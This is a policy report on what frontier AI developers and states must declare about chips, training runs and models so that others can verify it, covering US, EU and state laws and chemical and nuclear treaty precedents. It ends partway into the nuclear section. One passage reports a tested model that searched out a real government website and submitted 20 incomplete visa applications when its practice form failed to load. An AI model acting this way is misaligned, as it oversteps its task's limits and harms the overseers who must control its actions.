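# Declaring frontier AI compute and capabilities: what must be reported so that others can verify it

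## What is a declaration, and what must it let others check?

In AI governance, a declaration is a report that an AI developer, data center operator or state must make about its own chips, training runs, models or their use. Verification means checking whether that report is true, or whether whoever made it is following a rule. The verifier may be a national regulator, an auditor, a foreign state or an international agency. Several laws already require developers to report on their largest models, and researchers have drafted treaties that would require states to declare much more. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines verifiability as how well states can tell whether others are complying with an agreement, and says that the agreement's political prospects can depend on it.

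The declaration comes first because a verifier needs a claim to test. Suppose an inspector finds a warehouse full of AI chips. If the owner never had to report anything, the inspector learns only that somebody has a lot of chips. But if the owner has declared that it keeps no chips there, the warehouse is evidence of a false report. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, assume throughout that parties declare first, a verifier then checks at intervals, and enforcement may follow. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect most existing chips to come under an international agreement through the declarations that states make on joining. Detection then only has to find what those declarations left out.

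### Compute, and why it is the easiest thing to check

Developers train an AI model by using chips to adjust its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, for customers or inside the company, is called inference. Both take an enormous amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition, on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros.

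Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easily confused with FLOP. A compute threshold is the level above which some duty applies. It can be set in FLOP, to cover individual training runs, or in FLOP/s, to cover equipment regardless of how its owner uses it.

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, compares each chip's rated speed with the H100's, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives as 1,979 trillion low-precision (8-bit) operations per second. On this scale, about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a campus in Indiana come to 470,000 H100-equivalents. The unit measures how much computing chips could do at their rated speed, not how much they did.

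A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so that they can work on one task. A data center is the building, and it may house several clusters. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" only for clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips, and for work that uses thousands of them for several months. They also count chips spread across many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

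Code and ideas matter a great deal to AI, but declarations are built around hardware mostly because code and ideas leave so little to inspect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief of June 2025, gives five reasons for starting with compute: advanced AI requires it; large installations are detectable; governments can withhold chips in a way that they cannot withhold an algorithm; the amount is measurable; and few companies control the supply, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Baker and colleagues compare compute with electricity, which has too many other uses to be a good thing to track, and with stored data and algorithms, which take up too little space. Accounting for chips therefore intrudes less on people who aren't developing advanced AI.

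Compute is still only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a fixed amount of compute become more capable as methods improve, so a threshold that looks cautious today may not stay so. Outside observation is also limited. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. They cite work by Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but located the buildings for only 15% of them. (Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a fuller search would locate more.) Locating a facility also does not reveal what its chips are computing.

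Acme, an invented developer, can serve as an example. It uses 300,000 H100-equivalents across several data centers, some its own and some rented. That would make it a serious developer but not a leading one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later. It puts SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers it covers, at 615,000 at the end of 2025. The world total is around 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

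### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. A declaration can have one of these properties without the other, and a verifier has to check them in different ways.

Suppose Acme's declaration understates its compute by 60,000 H100-equivalents. Acme may have reported 40,000 at a site that holds 100,000. That is a failure of correctness, and an inspector who counts the chips there will find it. Or Acme may have described every listed site accurately but left out a site that holds 60,000. The declaration then fails on completeness, and an inspector could check every listed site without finding an error or any sign of the missing one. On the estimate above, satellites would probably find 60,000 chips in one place, but they might well miss the same chips spread across a dozen small buildings.

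Acme could also declare all of its chips but omit a month-long training run that it carried out on them. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from hiding a site because a verifier looks for an undeclared run by accounting for the time of chips it already knows about, whereas it has to search for an undeclared cluster.

They adapted this scheme from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons keep their nuclear material in peaceful use. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) lists three things its inspectors try to detect in states with comprehensive agreements: diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For AI compute, fairly close counterparts are a false entry about a declared cluster, an undeclared run on a declared cluster, and an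 undeclared cluster.

The IAEA learned the importance of completeness from Iraq. Its inspectors had concentrated on material at the facilities that states declared. Then in 1991 the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons program in Iraq (US Department of Energy, 2021). Checking Iraq's declared facilities more carefully would not necessarily have exposed work at undeclared ones. In 1995 the agency's Board reaffirmed that safeguards should cover completeness as well as correctness. *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013) describes verifying both as the agency's right and obligation.

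Inspectors may have the right to check a declaration but still be unable to do so. According to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, they cannot effectively check whether a state has declared everything without a high level of cooperation from that state. The IAEA therefore promises credible assurance, not absolute assurance, and it would be odd to hold AI verification to a higher standard. But weak points still matter a great deal. Baker and colleagues argue that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly its chance at its weakest point, because a rational violator will go there. Even excellent inspections of declared sites therefore do little good if nobody looks for undeclared ones.

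A correct and complete declaration can still describe a violation. Baker and colleagues give the case of a developer that openly declares a release and hopes nobody notices that it lacked the required approval. The verifier has to compare the declared conduct with the rule, and only then does the accuracy of the report do any work. (Whether the rule makes anyone safer is yet another matter, and no amount of checking declarations will settle it.)

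### What can be declared, and in how much detail

Acme might have to report on five subjects: its chips and sites, its training runs, its compute allocation, its models' dangerous capabilities, and their deployment form. Compute allocation is how Acme divides its computing power among research, training, serving customers, safeguards and idle capacity. Dangerous capabilities are those that could enable severe harm, such as help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. Deployment form covers who can use a model, including inside the company, how they access it, which safeguards apply, and how much it is used. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who tests only public products would miss deployments that the public never sees.

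Each subject allows three levels of detail. A category declaration only places something in a class or range. A quantity declaration gives a number, the method used to get it, and a margin of error. A supporting record is a log, test result or inventory that others can use to recompute or test the number. The table shows what each might look like for Acme.

| Subject | Category | Quantity | Supporting record |
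|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and sites | "Large operator" | H100-equivalents at each site | Inventory by serial number; purchase and power records |
| Training runs | "Above 10^26 FLOP" | Total FLOP for each run | Logs of which chips ran, and for how long |
| Compute allocation | "Mainly research" | Share of chip time for each use | Job records from every cluster |
| Dangerous capabilities | "High cyber capability" | Score on a named test, with the number of attempts | Test tasks, settings and full transcripts |
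| Deployment form | "Limited release" | Number of users and volume of use | Access lists and usage logs |

A number can be of little use without its definition. OpenAI has disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI had to guess whether that figure covered only the computing equipment, which it considered 90% likely, or the whole facility, including cooling. It was also unsure whether the figure included the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models, which could add up to about a quarter. The mix of chips was uncertain too, and Epoch AI's estimate ranged from 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. A few sentences from OpenAI about its method would have narrowed that range.

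The main drawback of a more detailed declaration is that it reveals more sensitive information. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of who owns which chips less sensitive than declarations of use, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. In the scheme they describe, records of use would include model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) and training code, which are the core of what an AI company has to sell. How much detail a verifier should demand depends on what the declaration is for.

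### Three purposes

Sometimes a government only wants to know whom to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Compute is useful here because it tracks capability and risk tolerably well, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. For this purpose, declaring whether a model is above or below the threshold is mostly enough. The regulator hardly needs to know how far above the threshold a very large run is, but a developer close to the threshold needs a careful number, if only to know which category it is in.

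For early warning, a rough figure in advance is more useful than an exact one a year later. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would verify that notice before granting access. The declared figure must also change as the developer's compute changes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, but a report that it had "more than 50,000 H100-equivalents" would have been true throughout and would not have shown that growth.

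The most demanding purpose is to prove that a party is keeping to a limit. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt the development of superintelligence, propose a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Under such a treaty, Acme would have to show that it had not carried out any prohibited runs, and a list of the runs it did carry out cannot show that by itself.

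*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, which compares what the declared chips could have computed in a period with the work declared for that period. A data center's operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier tests the register, for instance by re-running some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then argues that the hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden training run. For this to work, the declaration must include quantities and supporting records, and it must be complete. If Acme leaves its 60,000-chip site off the list, even a perfect account of its other chips can't show what ran there.

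## What do AI laws require to be reported?

The United States was among the first to demand declarations about large training runs and clusters, but it dropped the attempt within fifteen months. The European Union now has the most detailed requirements. Developers must record how much compute they used to train a model and give a regulator the figure on request. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly cover safety plans and incidents, and they use compute as one factor in deciding which developers must comply. None of these laws requires a company to account for all of its chips.

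### The American attempt, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Department was to collect reports on models and computing clusters. Companies developing powerful general models had to report their training activity, who held the model weights, how they protected both from attack, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power, even if they rented out the chips and trained no models themselves.

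The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with a mandatory survey, which it sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. It then drafted a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) published as a proposal on September 11.

The proposed rule would have applied to any training run of more than 10^26 operations. It would also have applied to any cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second if its machines were connected, directly or through other machines, by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS specified some of the counting rules. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, and a cluster's speed excluded any gain from "sparsity", a chip feature that raises the rated speed by skipping zeros. Models trained mainly on biological sequences had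 a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

The thresholds for runs and clusters are roughly consistent. A cluster at 10^20 operations per second would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed. But the proposal did not say which number format to use when rating a cluster. The threshold comes to about 50,000 H100s at the 8-bit speed that Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents, and about 100,000 at 16-bit, where the chip is half as fast. An operator with 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued that its cluster was below the threshold.

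The definition of a cluster left another gap. Biden's order had counted only machines in a single data center, with links above 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single-data-center condition but raised the minimum link speed. If Acme had kept its 300,000 H100-equivalents at seven sites of about 43,000 each, with links below that speed between them, it would have had no cluster to report, even though it would have been one of the larger AI operators in the country. It would still have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, including one spread across the seven sites.

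Companies would have had to email BIS by the 15th of April, July, October and January, listing reportable activities, including any planned for the next six months. Six months' notice is much more than most current laws give. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit any answer BIS judged incomplete, and seven days to respond to a request for clarification. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that reporting would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year.

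Under the proposal, a company that had reported an activity and had nothing further to report had to affirm this in writing for each of the next seven quarters. A developer that wanted to hide a run during that time would have to make a false statement on a known date, which is easier to prove and probably easier to punish than silence. The weakness is that the requirement did not apply to companies that had never reported anything.

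The proposal was vaguer about what companies would have to tell BIS. It listed four subjects for the follow-up questions: training activities and their security; ownership and protection of the weights; red-team results and the measures taken in response; and anything else bearing on safety or national security. The list left out the total FLOP of a run. It also left out the location and computing power of a cluster, which the order had explicitly demanded. BIS could have asked for all of these, because the list was a minimum, but the only compute information the rule itself guaranteed was that some run or cluster had exceeded a threshold.

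BIS also proposed only a limited procedure for checking answers. It called a response incomplete if answers were missing, not if the company had left out a data center. The underlying statute, the Defense Production Act, lets the president inspect a company's books, records and premises and take sworn testimony. BIS therefore had a legal basis for serious verification, but the proposal did not describe any routine use of it.

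The rule was never finalized. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, which contained the instruction the rule was meant to carry out.

### The European Union asks for the number

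The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Article 51's presumption about models above 10^25 FLOP, mentioned earlier, puts them in a class with "systemic risk", whose developers have further duties.

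Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Reaching the threshold creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which the developer may contest with other evidence. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria in Annex XIII that include the number of parameters (the model's weights), the size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of registered users.

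Like the American proposal, the European law uses compute to decide who must report. It differs in also requiring developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation (Article 53 and Annex XI), though developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt. The documentation must cover the computing resources used for training, such as the number of floating-point operations, along with training time and known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must record the amount of compute even if it is far above every threshold.

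The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, also from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, and the form is unusually relevant here because it has precise and coarse versions of the same fields, for different readers. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gets the precise versions:

- **Size.** The developer gives the AI Office the number of parameters to at least two significant figures. The coarse version is a choice of ranges, such as 100 billion to 500 billion.
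- **Training compute.** The AI Office gets at least two significant figures, for which the form's example is 2.4 × 10^25. The coarse version is only an order of magnitude.
- **Training time.** The AI Office gets the number of days and the number of chip-days for each type of chip, to at least one significant figure. The coarse version is a range, such as one to three months.

The form also has fields for training energy, the compute needed to run the model on a benchmark task, and the method behind the estimates. The method field matters because a developer can report a number to two significant figures and still be badly wrong. For example, Acme could declare a precise total that leaves out the compute it spent on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

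The AI Office can also check the precise answers against one another. Suppose Acme declares 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and 200,000 H100-days. At the H100's rated 8-bit speed, that many chip-days could produce at most 3.4 × 10^25 operations, so Acme would be claiming that its chips ran at 70% of their theoretical maximum, well above what large training runs usually achieve. Acme might have a good explanation, or it might have left out some chip-days, but either way the AI Office could ask it to explain the high figure. If Acme had declared only "10^25" and "one to three months", the AI Office could not have made this check.

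For models with systemic risk, the Code's safety chapter also requires a Model Report, which the developer normally sends to the AI Office before releasing the model. The report covers what the model can do, how the developer expects people to use it, how the developer identified and tested for severe risks, which safeguards it chose, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and supply more on request. This is one of the few places in current AI regulation where a developer must send supporting records along with its conclusions. Five samples are too few to confirm a success rate, but they may show that a test was too easy or that the model failed because of a faulty test setup.

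After release, signatories must report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm. They have two days if a model disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of the weights, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property.

The EU system has several limits as a basis for verification. Developers keep most of the documentation in their own files until the AI Office asks for it, so in practice the AI Office has to decide what to look for. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which does not contain the form. Both remain bound by the Act, but they can choose another way to show that they comply. The duties also apply to models that a developer puts on the European market, so the file would mostly omit Acme's abandoned runs and its idle or rented-out chips. The AI Office could learn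 that one model took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP without learning what share of Acme's computing that represented.

The EU AI Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to impose fines for breaking these duties began a year after they first applied. The Commission can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can fine developers that break the duties, refuse a request, or supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

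### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a report that states the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarizes its risk assessments.

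Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose and communicate to the office. This is valuable because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. But the developer summarizes its own assessment, and the law does not require it to state how many people or automated agents use the model, what they use it for, or how much compute this takes.

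Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. They may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish if they describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can later use the full version to compare what a company told the public with what it knew.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have most of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the power to check. The report treats this public checking as unfinished. It calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.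 This seems right, because a state can only check a claim that is specific enough to be proved wrong, and a developer that writes its own framework has some freedom to avoid such claims.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows the same model with stricter deadlines. Its threshold is again 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, developers must count the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification they carry out. The $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue. Large developers must register with DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026.

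*Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (Infobae, 2026) reports that a developer has 72 hours to tell DIGIT about a critical safety incident. This period starts when the developer determines that an incident happened, or learns of facts that would reasonably suggest one. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send DIGIT quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use. Members of the public can report suspected incidents too, which gives DIGIT at least one source of information that developers do not control.

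The guide in the National Law Review also advises companies to prepare a "coverage memorandum" that records their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York. A careful developer will calculate its compute, because otherwise it can't know whether the law applies. But the figure stays in the company's own legal files, and DIGIT learns only that the company has registered.

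New York has more people to check what companies report than California's statute provides for. A new research center at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also says the state can act against companies that fail to register, though a spokesperson would not explain how. The publicity would presumably hurt a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue more than the fine.

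Illinois has gone further on auditing. Its SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 with duties similar to those of California and New York, and it adds independent audits of compliance. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules from late 2026, says that these will be annual and begin in 2028. An auditor can find out whether a developer did what it had promised, which neither a summary nor a published framework can establish. But audits of compliance examine the duties that the law contains. If the law does not require a developer to declare its compute, an auditor will probably look at the figure only to confirm that the developer is covered. (Connecticut has a narrower law, which Tam describes as focused on internal risk reporting and protection for whistleblowers.)

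Under the revenue test in these state laws, a well-funded developer could train very large models for years without selling much, and avoid the safety framework and quarterly summary requirements the whole time. Judging by Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a federal bill drafted by Anthropic may address this gap. The policy framework on which Anthropic based the bill would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

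### Washington since June 2026

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026, mostly by asking for cooperation. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies will use classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, not compute, to decide which models the order covers.

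There is a good case for this choice, since cyber capability is closer than FLOP to what the government is worried about. But it makes the system much harder for outsiders to follow. Anyone with a decent estimate of a model's training compute can tell whether it crosses a 10^26 FLOP threshold, but only the government and the company know whether it passed a secret test. The Congressional Research Service also says coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the then-confidential framework for these reviews.

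On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check that their internal controls work, have an outside auditor or evaluator check them again, and report the results to an independent committee of the board.

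The accord clearly falls short as a declaration regime because the reports go no further than the company's own board. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, although the signatories say they will meet regularly to agree on standards. Two companies could both truthfully declare that an auditor had approved their controls, even if the audits were so different that the declarations were barely comparable.

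The Trump administration soon began to describe incident reporting as mandatory. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website. According to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form and looked for the real one when the copy failed to load. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had set up days before, responded that AI developers must disclose such incidents immediately. According to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the task force called disclosure a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement.

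This is probably not a legal duty. At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defense official, to build a system for companies to report incidents. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Two days later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting, according to the summary of his television interview in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027. In the meantime, three federal agencies have published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, which are also voluntary.

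The visa applications also show why incident reports need supporting records. The model submitted one application in May and 19 in August, and Anthropic told the State Department in October. It is far from clear that the episode would have counted as a critical incident under New York's 72-hour rule, since no harm came of it. If it had, and the rule had been in force, whether Anthropic reported on time would have depended on when its staff first learned what the model had done. Only the company's internal logs and messages could establish when that was.

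Congress is considering several bills that would impose mandatory federal requirements but has not yet passed any of them, according to Tam's survey. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Anthropic's draft would require developers to report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators registered with the department to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. It would also override some state laws on the same subjects. A plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, described in DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026), would require companies to disclose AI's role in developing their new models. This would cover compute allocation at least indirectly,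 which no law in force does.

### Compute as a trigger and compute as a declared figure

The table sets out the main duties, including the American proposal that lapsed.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Content | Timing | Recipient | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce proposal (2024, lapsed) | Developers and cluster owners | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Planned activity; then answers on security, weights and red-team tests | Quarterly; answers within 30 days | BIS | BIS |
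| EU AI Act: notification | Developers of general-purpose models | More than 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Within two weeks | European Commission | AI Office |
| EU AI Act: documentation | Developers of general-purpose models | Roughly 10^23 FLOP | Training compute, time, energy, data and design | On request | AI Office and national authorities | AI Office |
| EU Code: Model Report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Systemic-risk status | Risk assessment, safeguards and test samples | Normally before release | AI Office | AI Office |
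| California SB 53 | Mainly large developers | More than 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue for most duties | Safety framework, model reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | At release; quarterly; incidents within 15 days | Public and Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Mainly large developers | As in California | As in California, plus registration | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | Public and DIGIT | DIGIT, with a state research center |
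| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Similar to California and New York | Similar to California and New York | Audits yearly from 2028 | State and public | Independent auditors |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Six signatories | Signature | Results of internal and external checks | No common schedule | Each company's board | Outside auditor or evaluator |

The two state laws with a stated compute threshold, California's and New York's, use it only to decide who is covered. Suppose Acme, with revenue above $500 million, trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and its successor with 9 × 10^26. California would receive the same kinds of documents for both, and Acme would not have to disclose in them that the second run used more than four times as much compute. Under the European form, Acme would have to give the AI Office both numbers if the office asked.

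The reporting requirements differ because the laws have different purposes. California's law is meant to make large developers write safety plans and follow them, so the state mainly needs to know who those developers are. The EU also uses its threshold to sort developers, but it requires a technical file that its regulator can examine. Only Biden's order treated the country's computing capacity as something the government should know about for its own sake, and the rule proposed under it was much less specific than the order.

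The evidence suggests that most developers won't publish their training compute unless a law requires it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The average score was 40 in the 2025 edition, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of that drop may reflect new indicators and newly added companies rather than greater secrecy. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least, along with training data and how people use the models after release. IBM scored 95, which suggests that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business, although IBM does not train models at the scale these laws mainly cover.

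## What do chemical, nuclear and biological treaties require states to declare?

No AI law in force makes a company account for everything it owns. Governments have accepted a similar duty for dangerous chemicals, nuclear material and long-range missiles, but for biology they exchange only voluntary reports. The detail reported varies widely between these regimes, and their history gives a fairly good idea of which details help other countries catch a false report.

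### Chemicals: exact tonnages for some, ranges for others

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, because industry needs many of the ingredients of chemical weapons and the treaty can't ban them all. Schedule 1 contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. *Controlled Chemicals*, a guide from the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, gives two examples: phosgene, a former weapon that now goes into plastics, and triethanolamine, which is in many shampoos.

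The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires countries to declare exact quantities of Schedule 2 chemicals. For each site, a country reports how much of each chemical the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the past year, what the chemical was for, and how much the site expects to handle next year and when. The country must declare any extra activity planned later at least five days before it begins. It also reports each plant's production capacity. A country that declares 50 tonnes from a plant that can make 500 tonnes a year will have to explain the difference.

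A country must declare a site that handled more than 1 kilogram of BZ (an incapacitating agent), 100 kilograms of the other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, or 1 tonne of the schedule's remaining chemicals. The test applies to each of the previous three years and the year ahead, so one year below the threshold doesn't remove a site from the system. Routine inspections begin at ten times these amounts. This gap is useful because the OPCW may already have several years of figures for a site by the time it grows large enough to inspect. The EU's AI Act has a roughly similar gap between the thresholds for its documentation duties and its heavier duties.

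Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and can stay at a Schedule 2 site for up to 96 hours. They compare the plant's records with the declared amounts, look at feed lines, flow meters and waste handling, and take samples to check whether the plant has made any undeclared listed chemicals. The OPCW picks sites so that operators can't predict the date, though it can't routinely inspect any site more than twice a year. Other member countries can ask for a list of the sites and what each one does, but the list leaves out tonnages.

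For Schedule 3 chemicals, countries declare production only as a range. The text of the convention on acts.co.za, a South African legal site, gives five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. A plant could increase its output from 1,100 tonnes to 9,900 without changing its declaration. If AI developers declared their chips in ranges this wide, Acme could grow from 110,000 H100-equivalents to 900,000 and still file the same declaration.

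Inspectors also examine Schedule 3 plants less closely, even though the declared figures are vague. Schedule 3 inspections start at 200 tonnes, last at most 24 hours, and come with 120 hours' notice. Inspectors see the plant's records only if they and the host country agree that this would help. They check that the plant is broadly what the country declared and is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, but they do not try to work out the tonnage.

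Declaring phosgene production in ranges is reasonable because the convention sets no limit on how much a country may produce. Making 8,000 tonnes instead of 2,000 does not affect whether a plant complied, but making a single batch of sarin would. Ranges are good enough when no rule depends on where in the range the true figure lies, so they would not work for a treaty that capped phosgene production at 5,000 tonnes.

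The convention also covers many plants that make no listed chemical. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, a country must declare any site that synthesized more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals in a year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making an organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons. Such a plant may serve only peaceful purposes, but its owner could convert it to make weapons. Similarly, a data center may never have trained a large model but could easily do so.

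International trade provides another check, because the exporting and importing countries each declare what crossed the border. The two figures often failed to match, though not necessarily because anyone lied. The WTO reports that countries lacked a common understanding of the words "import" and "export". It took the convention's members eleven years, until 2008, to agree that an import, for declarations, meant a physical movement of the chemical. Such a delay over a seemingly obvious term suggests that states may also struggle to agree on a definition of "training run".

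### Nuclear material: accounts that have to balance

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for their safeguards agreements.

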